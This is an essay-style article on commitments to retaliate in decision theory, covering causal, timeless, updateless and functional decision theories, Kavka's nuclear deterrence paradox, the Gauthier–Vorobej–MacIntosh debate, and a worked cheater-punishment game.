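# Commitments to retaliate and the risk of cycles of revenge in decision theory

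## Why carrying out a punishment is a problem for rational choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Game theory covers cases in which several agents choose and each one's result depends on the others. Punishment is hard to justify in both. A threat to punish can prevent a wrong, but it only has to be carried out if it fails. By then the wrong has already happened, and punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off. Since 2009 a group of writers around the online forum LessWrong has developed decision theories on which it can be rational to punish despite this loss, because people who would do so suffer fewer wrongs. The worry is what happens when both sides of a quarrel follow such a theory, or when one side is mistaken about who did what.

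### The shopkeeper and the thief

A thief takes $50 worth of goods from a small shop and sells them the same afternoon. The shopkeeper would spend $200 in fees and lost trade to track him down, and would recover nothing. If caught, the thief would end up $300 worse off than if he had not stolen. The shop will close permanently tomorrow, so no other thief will learn from what the shopkeeper does.

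| What happens | Shopkeeper | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | $0 | $0 |
| Theft, no pursuit | −$50 | +$50 |
| Theft, then pursuit | −$250 | −$300 |

A thief who knows these figures and cares only about money stays away if he puts the chance of pursuit above one in seven. So the shopkeeper gains from a threat that the thief believes, and gains nothing from one that he doesn't. But once the goods are gone, the shopkeeper is choosing between losing $50 and losing $250, and the extra $200 buys him nothing at all. A thief who can do this sum will ignore the threat and steal. (If the shop stayed open, a pursuit might scare off the next ten thieves, and then it would be an ordinary investment. The puzzle concerns punishment that brings no such return.)

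Game theorists analyse the case in terms of policies. A policy is a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation it might face. The shopkeeper has two possible policies, "pursue if robbed" and "let it go if robbed". A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has two equilibria. In one, the thief steals and the shopkeeper lets it go. In the other, the shopkeeper's policy is to pursue, and the thief stays away because stealing would leave him worse off. The shopkeeper then has no reason to change his policy, since he never has to carry it out.

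That peaceful equilibrium depends on a threat the shopkeeper would regret carrying out. Game theorists therefore often require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which every threat would be worth carrying out if the time came. They usually find one by backward induction, working out the last choice in the game first, then the choice before it, and so on back to the start. Here the shopkeeper chooses last and would let a theft go, so the thief steals.

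The same problem arises outside crime. In *Extensive-form games and subgame-perfect equilibrium*, an established firm threatens to fight a newcomer to keep it out of the market. Once the newcomer has entered, the firm's payoff would be −1 from fighting and 1 from making room, so the newcomer need not take the threat seriously. In *Strategic moves and commitment*, a customer threatens to complain about poor service. The customer's payoff is −1 from complaining and 1 from staying silent, so the company, which earns 2 from bad service and 1 from good, continues to serve badly.

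The obvious remedy is precommitment, which means binding oneself now to do something later, even if it is no longer in one's interest. The shopkeeper might hire a detective agency in advance, on a contract he cannot cancel, to hunt down anyone who robs him. That would be a retributive commitment, a precommitment to harm whoever commits a specified wrong, even though doing so leaves one worse off. He should also put a notice in the window, because the commitment can deter only people who know about it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row chooses whether to trust Column or guard against him, and Column then chooses whether to play fair or exploit Row. Trust and fair play bring Row 4 and Column 3. Trust and exploitation bring Row 1 and Column 4, and guarding against an exploiter brings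 2 each. Column would like to bind himself to play fair, but if Row doesn't know he has done so, Row guards anyway and Column gets 1, his worst result. Yudkowsky adds that Column would do better still to bind himself to play fair only if Row trusts him, which makes the commitment a policy and gives Row a further reason to trust. Retributive commitments are also conditional, since they require punishment only if someone commits the wrong.

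### Four decision theories and Parfit's hitchhiker

Contracts and notices cost money, and people often face a situation before they have had time to prepare for it. This raises the question of whether a rational agent would act as if it had committed itself when it never did. The standard test case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers him a lift into town if he agrees to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She can't enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. The question is whether a rational traveller would pay after reaching town.

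If the driver is equally likely to misjudge either kind of traveller, those who would pay lose about $11,000 on average and those who would refuse lose $990,000. With these stakes, payers do better on average even if her predictions are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects from now on. A traveller who follows CDT refuses to pay once he is in town, because paying would leave him $1,000 poorer and nothing he does can put him back in the desert. He can foresee this while still in the desert, so he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him there. He would gladly have signed a binding contract if anyone had offered him one. Similarly, a shopkeeper who follows CDT would hire the agency before the theft if the price were right, but if he hadn't hired it, he would let the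 thief go. Commitments to retaliate are therefore not unique to the newer theories, which differ from CDT over what an agent should do when nothing binds it.

In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision process wherever that process is run or predicted. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) explains the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the first can infer what the second displays, although neither affects the other, because both carry out the same computation. Similarly, Yudkowsky points out in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that what the traveller's reasoning would conclude in town also determines what he expects of himself in the desert, and that this expectation shows on his face. The traveller therefore reasons that he would have died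 if his way of deciding led to refusal, so he pays. The argument is strongest when the driver never errs. If the driver can err, a traveller who takes it as given that he has arrived can wonder whether he would have got his lift even if he were going to refuse.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) closes that gap. A UDT agent follows the policy that was best by its starting beliefs, whatever it has since observed. "Pay on reaching town" was the best policy when the traveller's rescue was still in doubt, and seeing the town doesn't change that. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) applies the idea to a harsher case, counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on heads. The coin has come up heads, and the predictor asks for the $100. Before the toss, the policy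 of paying was worth $4,950 on average if the predictions are accurate, so a UDT agent pays, knowing it will get nothing back. Yudkowsky conceded in 2009 that TDT left some problems unsolved and that the updateless approach might have solved one of them.

The robbed shopkeeper resembles the agent who has just seen heads. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, describes a similar case in which Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down and beat him if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Following through is rational under UDT if Bob had a low probability of stealing from people who follow through. To see how low that probability must be in the shopkeeper's case, imagine 100 shopkeepers in his position, each facing one person who would rob a lenient shop. If all the shopkeepers are lenient, they lose $5,000 in total. If they all pursue thieves, they lose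 $250 for each person who steals anyway, so they do better by pursuing if fewer than 20 people steal.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later theory by Yudkowsky and Soares in the same family as TDT and UDT. A CDT agent imagines changing its act and whatever the act causes. An FDT agent imagines changing the output of the mathematical function it uses to decide, and everything that depends on that output, including other people's accurate predictions of it. If V is the value of the result and x is what the agent has observed, a CDT agent selects the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x), and an FDT agent selects the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(x) = a)). The operator "do" means setting one quantity by hand and recalculating only what depends on it. A CDT agent conditions on x as a fact, while an FDT agent uses x only to identify which output of the function it is choosing.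 The traveller who follows FDT therefore doesn't treat his rescue as settled when he considers refusing to pay, and he pays. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, such agents "simply act as they would have ideally precommitted to act", and the version they prefer selects whole policies, as UDT does.

They also admit that nobody has a general method for working out what depends on a decision function and what doesn't, which is a serious gap when the theory is applied to punishment. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens modelling another agent's decision function to judging that agent by reputation, which is roughly what thieves do with shopkeepers. A thief who has watched a particular shopkeeper for years may be tracking how he decides, but a thief who assumes that all shopkeepers are soft would have stolen from him whatever he had resolved to do.

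The hitchhiker's survival does not persuade defenders of CDT. A puzzle that Yudkowsky and Soares regard as equivalent illustrates their reply. An agent faces two transparent boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other $1,000,000, and knows that a predictor filled the second only because it expected the agent to leave the first behind. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though most people who choose rationally in such a setting will leave with $1,000 and most who choose irrationally will leave with a million. Both sides accept these payoffs, but Yudkowsky and Soares judge a way of deciding by how well the people who use it do, while Schwarz judges an act by what it achieves in the agent's actual situation. By his standard, becoming someone who punishes can be rational even when carrying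 out the punishment is not.

The hitchhiker case also makes the newer theories look a little better than it should. The hitchhiker pays $1,000 in town because the driver judged him correctly, and that judgment saved his life. The shopkeeper, however, has to pursue a thief only when his policy has failed to deter one. If thieves could read him as well as the driver reads the hitchhiker, a shopkeeper who pursues would hardly ever be robbed, so a theft suggests that the thief misjudged him, didn't care, or never considered what he would do. The argument for paying the driver therefore doesn't show that real deterrence works well enough to justify the pursuit. The same difficulty arises in Gregory Kavka's dilemma about nuclear deterrence and, on a small scale, in a two-move game about punishing a cheater.

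### Three outcomes that pass for revenge

Suppose the shopkeeper does go after the thief. One possibility is that he punishes the thief once, at a cost of $200, and the matter ends there. Spending the money gains him nothing by then, but he loses no more than $200, and under UDT that loss can be worth accepting because of the other thefts his commitment to punish deterred.

The thief may have made a commitment too, by letting it be known that he will burn down the premises of anyone who comes after him. Either man's commitment might have benefited him against an opponent who was free to back down. Together they produce a clash of commitments, a conflict in which two incompatible commitments are both carried out, with or without further rounds. The thief goes to prison and the shopkeeper loses the building, even if neither man misunderstood anything. The usual model is the game of chicken,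 in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Yudkowsky used the same image in the discussion below his 2009 post, where he was considering agents that choose their strategies in the light of each other's. He called the question of who goes first an open problem and said that his own understanding of it was shaky.

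In a cycle of revenge, each side treats the other's last punishment as a new wrong and punishes it. Suppose the thief took the goods because the shopkeeper owed him $50 in wages. He thinks he stole nothing and that the pursuit was an unprovoked attack, so he smashes the shop window. The shopkeeper thinks the pursuit was just, so he counts the broken window as a second crime and pursues the thief again. Neither has vowed to resist punishment as such. The cycle arises because both follow the rule "punish wrongs" but disagree about which acts were wrongs. It may escalate if each repays a little more than he received, or it may stay level, with one broken window for each pursuit, for as long as both can keep it up.

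These differences affect the shopkeeper's calculation, because the figure of 20 thieves in 100 assumed that a pursuit ends the matter. If reprisals typically raised his total loss to $1,000, pursuing would pay only when fewer than 5 in 100 stole regardless. A UDT agent who foresaw the reprisals would count them from the start and might well choose to be lenient, since UDT favours punishment only where a policy of punishing does best by the agent's starting beliefs. But those beliefs may be wrong, and the thief may have chosen his own policy in the same way, hoping that the shopkeeper would give in. This leaves open whether an agent following a theory that can make a single costly punishment rational would also end up in clashes and cycles of revenge, or whether the same reasoning would have kept it out of them.

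## Nuclear retaliation after deterrence has failed

In the 1950s, nuclear strategists faced the same problem as the shopkeeper who loses $200 by pursuing a thief for no gain, but with whole cities at stake. Frederick Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes the position that became influential then. On this view, fighting a full nuclear war would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but seriously threatening to fight one could be entirely rational. The view did not settle what a government should do if it had made the threat sincerely and was attacked anyway.

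### Kavka's dilemma in numbers

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a superpower, N, whose leaders believe that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will keep a rival from attacking. They expect the threat to work, but only if they mean it, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. They recognise that if the rival destroyed N, they would have conclusive moral reasons not to strike back. Retaliation would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might wipe out humanity.

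Kavka gives no figures, so suppose that an attack on N would kill 100 million people and that retaliation would kill another 100 million in the rival country. The probabilities below are also invented.

| | N would not retaliate | N would retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack over ten years | 20% | 1% |
| Deaths if the attack comes | 100 million | 200 million |
| Expected deaths, judged beforehand | 20 million | 2 million |

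Before any attack, the intention to retaliate saves 18 million lives on average. Once the rival has attacked, 100 million people are dead whatever N does, and retaliating kills 100 million more. If an attack kills A people, retaliation kills R more, and the chance of attack is p without the intention and q with it, then intending to retaliate leads to fewer expected deaths whenever q(A + R) is less than pA. If A and R are equal, the intention only has to cut the chance of attack by more than half.

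A successful bluff would do better, with 1 million expected deaths. On these figures, N should bluff unless the rival has more than about a 1 in 19 chance of detecting the bluff. Kavka grants that bluffing will usually be promising and that few real situations meet his conditions, though he notes that writers on strategy often claimed that only a real intention to retaliate would deter. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), also warns against finding a paradox in every case of deterrence. Sometimes forming the intention is a mistake simply because it is too risky or unlikely to work.

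Kavka's paradoxes are moral. He argues that it would be right for N's leaders to intend to do something wrong, but that they could not form this intention while remaining rational and good. This is because nobody can rationally intend to do what they think they will have conclusive reason not to do. His later toxin puzzle, which MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, compares with the nuclear case, raises the same difficulty with lower stakes. Someone offers to pay you $1 million if tonight you intend to drink a temporarily nauseating poison tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. Tomorrow you will have no reason to drink it, and you know that now, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

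Kavka traces the trouble to the fact that an intention is the end of one act, forming it, and the start of another, carrying it out. Usually the reasons for both acts agree. But the benefit of a deterrent intention comes from having it and the harm from acting on it, and if it works, nobody acts on it. N's leaders could get the benefit indirectly by handing control to people who badly want to punish, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. They could also turn themselves into such people, perhaps through re-education, a change Kavka calls self-corruption. All these methods ensure that retaliation would follow an attack, but none gives N's leaders a reason to retaliate if they still have a choice.

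### Gauthier's dispositions and Vorobej's objection

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that retaliating would be rational. As MacIntosh reconstructs the argument, intending to retaliate is rational because it minimises expected harm, and nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliating must be rational too. Put that baldly, the argument looks like wishful thinking. MacIntosh points out that retaliation isn't rational just because it would be convenient for N if it were.

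Gauthier has a better argument, which turns on dispositions, meaning settled ways of choosing. A leader who does whatever is best at each moment can't deter anyone who understands her. A leader who first adopts the most beneficial disposition and then acts on it can. Gauthier holds that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt, even when the act itself does only harm. The 2 million expected deaths in the table already include the 1% chance of a war that kills 200 million, and N's leaders accepted that chance when they chose to be retaliators. (UDT would also have them retaliate if that was the best policy by their starting beliefs.)

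In 1986 the philosopher Mark Vorobej accepted Gauthier's principle that a rational act is one that expresses the best disposition, but argued that it rules out the deterrence it was meant to defend. The best disposition for N's leaders is to retaliate until an attack happens, and then it is to hold fire. By Gauthier's principle, they should then drop the old disposition and spare the other country. And if retaliating would be irrational when the time came, they could not rationally have intended it in the first place.

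Gauthier replies that the leaders allowed for failure when they adopted the disposition, so allowing for it again after the attack is double counting. He adds that a disposition they would discard as soon as it failed would not have deterred anyone. MacIntosh sides with Vorobej. Before the attack, the risk of having to retaliate came with a chance of preventing the war. Afterwards that chance is gone, so the leaders face a different calculation, and making it is not double counting. MacIntosh also argues that Gauthier's principle gives contradictory instructions. It requires the leaders to retaliate if they apply it before the attack, but to refrain if they apply it again between the attack and the response. He can find no reason to give the earlier answer priority, except that doing so is convenient for deterrence.

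Gauthier could avoid the contradiction by making the disposition to retaliate irrevocable, so that the leader would act like a doomsday machine. That would deter, but MacIntosh doubts that the retaliation would then be anybody's choice. He compares it to giving someone a slow poison that has no antidote and then regretting it. The poisoner is responsible for the death, but he is not choosing it when it happens.

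### The bomb and the coconut

Derek Parfit, who devised the hitchhiker case, thought Gauthier's principle was false. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. Ann (the names are not Parfit's) always carries out her threats, and she regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to make Ben her slave. Ben's only way to stay free is to become someone who always ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, Ann threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. Ben ignores the threat, and they both die.

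Gauthier at first accepted that Ben's refusal was rational, because Ben had good reason to acquire the disposition behind it. He later decided that people need stick to a disposition only if they still have reason to believe that acquiring it made their lives go better. Ben learns from Ann's threat that it didn't, so he may hand over the coconut. Parfit then supposes that the disposition once saved Ben's life. It has still done him good on balance, so under the revised view he must again die for a coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The revised view has an equally odd result for N. A country attacked in the first year of its policy may choose not to retaliate, but one whose policy has already prevented two such wars would have to retaliate when the third came.

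Gauthier could instead ask whether the disposition is beneficial at the moment of acting, and Ben would then get off the island alive. But this test would also permit people to break a promise whenever they could profit by doing so in secret, and Gauthier built his theory to show that keeping such promises is rational.

In another of Parfit's examples, which he calls Schelling's Case after the strategist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the robber can see that threats are useless. Taking the drug is sensible, but while it lasts he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view this is rational too, since it results from a useful state of mind. Parfit finds that very hard to believe, and I think most readers will too. He concludes that it can be rational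 to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it.

Gauthier answered this kind of conclusion in an exchange with Lewis over nuclear weapons. Lewis thought that intending to retaliate could be rational but that retaliating could not. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit's rejoinder is that deterrence requires only the intention, and that any actual retaliation is an unwelcome side effect of it. By *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier no longer defended carrying out threats that had failed to deter, though he still held that it is rational to honour an assurance, such as a promise to cooperate.

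Parfit tells the island story to test a claim about rational action, but it also describes a clash of commitments. Ann's and Ben's rules are incompatible, but they do no harm while Ann remembers that Ben will refuse, since she then gains nothing by threatening him. If she forgets once and threatens him, both follow their rules and both die, so no further retaliation is possible. Ben might have protected himself by resolving to ignore threats except when refusal would be disastrous. Gauthier thinks he shouldn't, because any such exception could make the disposition less valuable in advance. Ann would then threaten only disasters. The story is limited as a model of revenge because Ann is an extortionist and neither of them is punishing a wrong.

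### Changing what the leaders want

MacIntosh thinks that Gauthier and his critics were all wrong to hold the leaders' preferences fixed. N's leaders begin by wanting as few deaths as possible. He argues that they can best serve this aim by changing it, so that they want as few deaths as possible unless the rival attacks, and want retaliation above everything else if it does. A rival who can see that they now have these preferences has good reason to be afraid.

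If the rival attacks anyway, MacIntosh's agent retaliates because that is what he now most wants to do, which is rational in the ordinary sense. He is not keeping a promise to his former self or obeying a mechanism in his head. He has lost his old wish to minimise deaths, so it gives him no reason to stop. Lewis and Kavka had considered a similar idea and objected that everything else the agent cares about might outweigh a new desire to retaliate. MacIntosh replies that the agent must revise his whole ranking of preferences, so that nothing outweighs retaliation after an attack. If a bystander offered to carry out the retaliation on condition that the agent became a pacifist again, the agent would accept, since the retaliation would still get done.

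This does answer Vorobej, because the agent's own values no longer favour restraint at any moment. But it also means that 100 million people die to satisfy a preference that the agent acquired in order to save lives. MacIntosh limits his defence to instrumental rationality and says that it would take another paper to show that the preference isn't morally monstrous.

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, makes an exception for enemies whose attack was already locked in, so that no threat could have prevented it. Retaliating against them would be pointless even by the reasoning that led the agent to become a retaliator. The agent should therefore come to prefer retaliation only against attackers whom his readiness to retaliate could have deterred. If half of the attacks that still occur in the table come from locked-in enemies, the exception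 lowers the expected deaths from 2 million to 1.5 million. MacIntosh stipulates that enemies can't choose which kind they are. If they could, they would have an incentive to lock themselves in first, leading to a commitment race.

### The appetite for revenge

People may not be able to change what they most want by deciding to, though MacIntosh suggests that they could at least arrange some conditioning. But many people may not need conditioning, because they already want revenge. Kavka mentions that a vengeful agent, who wants to punish serious wrongs however much this harms others, would have no trouble forming the intention to retaliate.

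*‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* (2017), an article on the psychology of deterrence, uses the appetite for revenge to explain why nuclear threats are credible. It claims that purely rational opponents should not believe each other's threats of a second strike. Yet few people doubt that a devastated country would strike back. The article argues that people expect pleasure from revenge, which distorts how they weigh costs and benefits. This tendency evolved partly because it deterred attackers, but avengers act because they want the other side to suffer, not because they are thinking about deterrence. Others believe their threats because they know the feeling themselves. In MacIntosh's terms, evolution has given people a desire to retaliate for its own sake, and the benefit comes from having the desire rather than from acting on it.

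The theory also offers an explanation of why states station small groups of advisers in allied countries. The advisers add little to the ally's defence, but their deaths would make the protecting country want revenge, and a potential attacker knows this.

This is a plausible account of human motives, but it is harder to assess as an explanation of nuclear peace. Much of the supporting evidence concerns primates, small communities and individual emotion, while a nuclear launch depends on governments and chains of command. In the article's example of a leader exploiting the idea, Richard Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war, but the ploy does not appear to have worked. The article also warns that leaders may mistake a calculating opponent for a hateful one and miss a chance to compromise.

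Kavka argues that it can be wrong for a partly corrupt agent to reform if deterrence depends on its corruption, and he suggests that the nuclear powers may be examples. If vengefulness does prevent wars, his reasoning implies that it can be wrong to try to cure it.

### When the alarm is false

The philosophers frame the dilemma around a real attack, so we have to infer what their positions imply about a false alarm. Suppose N's warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, and N's leaders believe it. If they launch, the rival has suffered a real first strike and is itself committed to retaliating. About 200 million people die, although neither government meant to start a war.

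On the views of Lewis, Vorobej and Parfit, N's leaders should hold fire without waiting to learn whether the alarm is true, because launching adds deaths either way. The weakness of this position is that a rival who knew they would reason this way might not have been deterred. If the leaders had handed control to a machine to fix this, it would be too late for them to act on their reasoning.

Under Gauthier's 1984 principle, N's launch would be rational if the disposition it expresses covers attacks that N's leaders reasonably believe to be real. The rival's reply would be rational for the same reason. The principle gives neither side a reason to stop the exchange unless one of them built an exception into its disposition beforehand.

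MacIntosh's agent is better placed, at least in theory. He wants to retaliate if his country has been attacked, so launching on a false alarm would go against both his new preference and his old one. He therefore has a reason to check whether the attack is real. His rule about locked-in enemies might also restrain the rival. If N's leaders believe that the war has begun and now want retaliation most of all, no threat from the rival could have stopped them, so the rival should treat N as undeterrable and not strike back. But the rival would have to recognize N's mistake within minutes, and a deliberate aggressor would also have a strong reason to claim that its attack was a mistake.

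The calculation in favor of the commitment should also include false alarms. Let f be the chance that, over the ten years, N launches by mistake and the rival replies. Expected deaths with the commitment then rise from 2 million to roughly 2 million plus 200 million times f. If f is above 9%, N would have done better without the commitment. A 1% chance each year is enough, since it comes to 9.6% over ten years. Leaders who included this risk from the start would want retaliation to be slow and easy to call off. But *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* identifies credible vengeance with retaliation that is guaranteed, irreversible, disproportionate and automatic, and each of those features makes a false alarm more dangerous.

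### Chosen grievances in grey-zone conflict

Nuclear war is an extreme case because, as MacIntosh observes, a failed threat leaves no survivors to play again. In a later chapter, *We Have Met the Grey Zone and He is Us*, he considers conflicts that continue, such as hacking, political interference and small seizures of land, which states keep below the threshold of open war. He models them with a thief who steals one penny at a time. Punishing any single theft costs more than a penny, so the victim always has a reason to wait and eventually has nothing left.

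MacIntosh again proposes a change of values. While the losses are still tolerable, the victim should pick a number of pennies, by tossing a coin if necessary, and come to regard the theft that brings the total to that number as an outrage. MacIntosh describes this as choosing to be aggrieved. Resolving to act at that point wouldn't be enough, because the victim would still have the usual reasons to let one more penny go.

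But the thief can do the same. He may think the victim was never entitled to the pennies and come to see the victim's resistance as the outrage. Both sides then have a reason to escalate, and MacIntosh concludes that they have entered a game of chicken. He doesn't think superior strength solves the problem. If the United States tried to win every such contest by refusing to yield, other countries would combine against it, and it would damage the trade it depends on. A cycle of revenge could also begin this way, since each side can now treat the other's response as a new wrong, although MacIntosh doesn't use the term.

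Chosen grievances may not be very credible. According to *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, opponents may doubt a threat of drastic punishment for crossing a line if crossing it does no real harm to the identity or welfare of whoever drew it. Its example is Barack Obama's red line over chemical weapons in Syria, which was crossed without consequences. A line chosen by coin toss would have the same problem, and a government could overcome it only by actually becoming as angry about the line as it claimed to be.

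MacIntosh advises calming these conflicts by first looking for something the parties can share. Russia and Ukraine both want Crimea, for instance, but if they want it for a port or for security, a lease or outside guarantees might serve both better than fighting. He also wants each side to come to value cooperation with others who value it too, or even to take some satisfaction in the other's success. Each would need evidence that the other had changed, because a side that becomes willing to yield while its opponent stays intransigent loses.

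## Punishing a cheater under timeless and updateless decision theory

The nuclear case combines the problem of carrying out a failed threat with the fate of millions of innocent people. A two-move game isolates the problem. First A decides whether to cheat B. If he does, B decides whether to punish him, which would leave her worse off too. Before the game she would like to commit to punishing him if he cheats, but once he has cheated she would rather not do it.

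The economist Robin Hanson raised this kind of punishment in a 2009 LessWrong discussion that included Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, as a familiar example of a plan that people stop wanting to carry out. Neither TDT nor UDT recommends retribution unconditionally. Yudkowsky said that a TDT agent might not punish once it knew that A had cheated, and a UDT agent punishes only if the policy of punishing had a good expected outcome at the outset.

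### When the commitment pays

Suppose B loses L when A cheats her, and punishing him costs her a further c. Let p0 be the chance that A cheats if her policy is to let it go, and p1 the chance that he cheats if her policy is to punish. A lenient B expects to lose p0 × L. A punishing B expects to lose p1 × (L + c), because she pays both amounts whenever the policy fails. She should therefore commit herself to punishing when

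p0 × L > p1 × (L + c).

Say that L is 10, c is 4 and p0 is 0.6. Whether the commitment pays then depends on how well it deters.

| | B lets it go | B punishes, strong deterrence | B punishes, weak deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A cheats | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B's loss if he does | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| B's expected loss beforehand | 6 | 1.4 | 7 |

Dividing through shows that p1/p0 must be less than L/(L + c), which here is 10/14. So the commitment has to put off at least 29% of the people who would cheat a lenient B. (The inequality for nuclear retaliation has the same form, with deaths in place of money.)

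p1 can be lower than p0 only if some people change their behaviour when they meet a punisher. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* makes this point about games with punishment, where the ability to commit matters only if some players are opportunists who cooperate when they think they face a committed punisher. If everyone who would cheat a lenient B would also cheat a punishing B, her commitment just raises her expected loss from 6 to 8.4.

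The opportunists also have to find out what B is like. In the model from *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, retaliation can evolve as a deterrent because others can observe recent punishments, though doing so reduces their payoff. Suppose half of the would-be cheats check B's record and all who check back off. Then p1 is 0.3 and she expects to lose 4.2, which is better than leniency. If a quarter check, p1 is 0.45 and she expects to lose 6.3, which is no better than leniency.

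Classical game theorists doubt that A could learn much in a game played only once. One participant in the 2009 discussion illustrated their view with a player who taps his baseball bat and talks about the cheats he has beaten up. This shouldn't impress anyone, because if it worked, a player with no intention of hitting anybody would do it too. Police reports of past beatings would be better evidence. But a player with a record to keep up is in a longer game, since he would beat up the next cheat partly to maintain that record.

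TDT and UDT are meant for cases in which A has another way to predict what B will do, such as running a simulation of her. Yudkowsky argues that if A can predict B equally well no matter when she decides, then people who bind themselves early do no better than people who make the same choice on the spot. B would then waste her money by paying for a contract. He is less sure that this holds in McClennen's game of trust, where Column may have to do something that Row can see.

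### Why the two theories part

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program that knows its own source code and must choose an output for its input, which consists of all its memories and sensory data. For B, the input includes the fact that A has cheated. A UDT agent chooses the response to that input that does best by its starting beliefs, counting the games in which the input never arrives. With strong deterrence, a policy of punishing has an expected loss of 1.4, compared with 6 for letting it go, so B punishes. Once A cheats, B carries out the part of her policy that covers cheating, without recalculating the policy.

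According to Dai, B usually changes her mind about punishing because she updates, which means she treats the cheating as a fact that she can no longer alter. If both players know that A can predict her, she should reason that deciding to punish makes it less likely that he would have cheated. But if deterrence is weak, the same reasoning favors not punishing. Another participant said that a UDT agent won't punish if the losses from punishing make committing to it worse than not punishing. She might therefore punish only one of two people who cheated her in exactly the same way, because only that person belonged to a group that her policy usually deters.

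A TDT agent does update. This causes no trouble for the hitchhiker, because reaching town is consistent with his belief that he would not have got the lift unless he were going to pay. B correspondingly believes that A would not have cheated if she were going to punish him, but A has cheated. Yudkowsky concluded that B must have been wrong to believe that A would not cheat a punisher, and that she may no longer have a motive to punish him once she learns this.

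Suppose, as in the strong deterrence case, that B starts out believing that 40 people in 100 would never cheat her, 50 would cheat her only if they expected leniency, and 10 would cheat her whatever she did. If she is a punisher and A reads her correctly, his cheating shows that he is one of the 10 she could not deter. A TDT agent who accepts this expects to lose 4 by punishing him and gain nothing. A UDT agent can accept the same conclusion and punish him anyway, because her policy of punishing also deters the 50 who would cheat her if they expected leniency.

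According to Yudkowsky, the cases differ because the hitchhiker's payoff depends on what he does in the situation he is actually in, while B's can depend on what she would do in a situation that never comes up. If B's threat works, she never carries it out. This dependence on hypothetical behavior puts the game outside the class of problems for which TDT is guaranteed to do best.

Yudkowsky also had doubts about UDT. If B is certain that A's choice depends on hers, and certain that she punishes, then it is logically impossible for A to cheat her, and it isn't clear what she should do if he cheats anyway. Yudkowsky's critic replied that B never needed certainty. From the beginning, she can allow for a 10% chance of being cheated, as in the example, so her policy already accounts for it. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the cheating showed that B was mistaken about which algorithm A runs,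 and the critic answered that a decision algorithm should be uncertain and never mistaken. That is sound advice for designing an agent, but it is less helpful to people, who are often surprised when someone cheats them.

A comment in a later LessWrong discussion of crime applied similar reasoning to criminal justice, under the name "subjunctive punishment". It argued that if people did not think it best to punish those who break the rules of cooperation, some others would not think it best to cooperate. People also cannot get the benefits of being the sort who would punish while sparing the criminal in front of them. The comment stressed that this reason for punishing holds even if the punishment causes no good. It also suggested that the feeling that a criminal deserves to suffer largely matches the conclusion of this reasoning, although nobody who has the feeling is doing the calculation.

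All this assumes that the punishers come out ahead overall, which is the condition the inequality tests. The comment also set aside the question of how severe a punishment can be before it stops being worthwhile. Another example from the same discussion shows how easily ordinary deterrence gets mixed in. A man murders his wife and would never murder anyone else. The least burdensome way to stop him from doing it again is to forbid him to remarry, but if that were the only penalty, other people might be more willing to murder their spouses. Even a CDT agent therefore has a reason to imprison him, because the sentence will affect people who have yet to decide. B has no such reason, because B plays only once and has no audience.

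### A cheat who commits himself first

A can choose a policy too, though so far we have only considered whether B's policy deters him. He might decide to cheat no matter what he predicts about B, expecting her to foresee this and realise that punishing him would be pointless. Dai raised this difficulty himself and said it left the problem only partly solved.

To see the whole game, suppose A gains 10 by cheating and loses 15 if B punishes him.

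| | A never cheats | A always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| B always punishes cheating | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: −14 |
| B never punishes | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +10, B: −10 |

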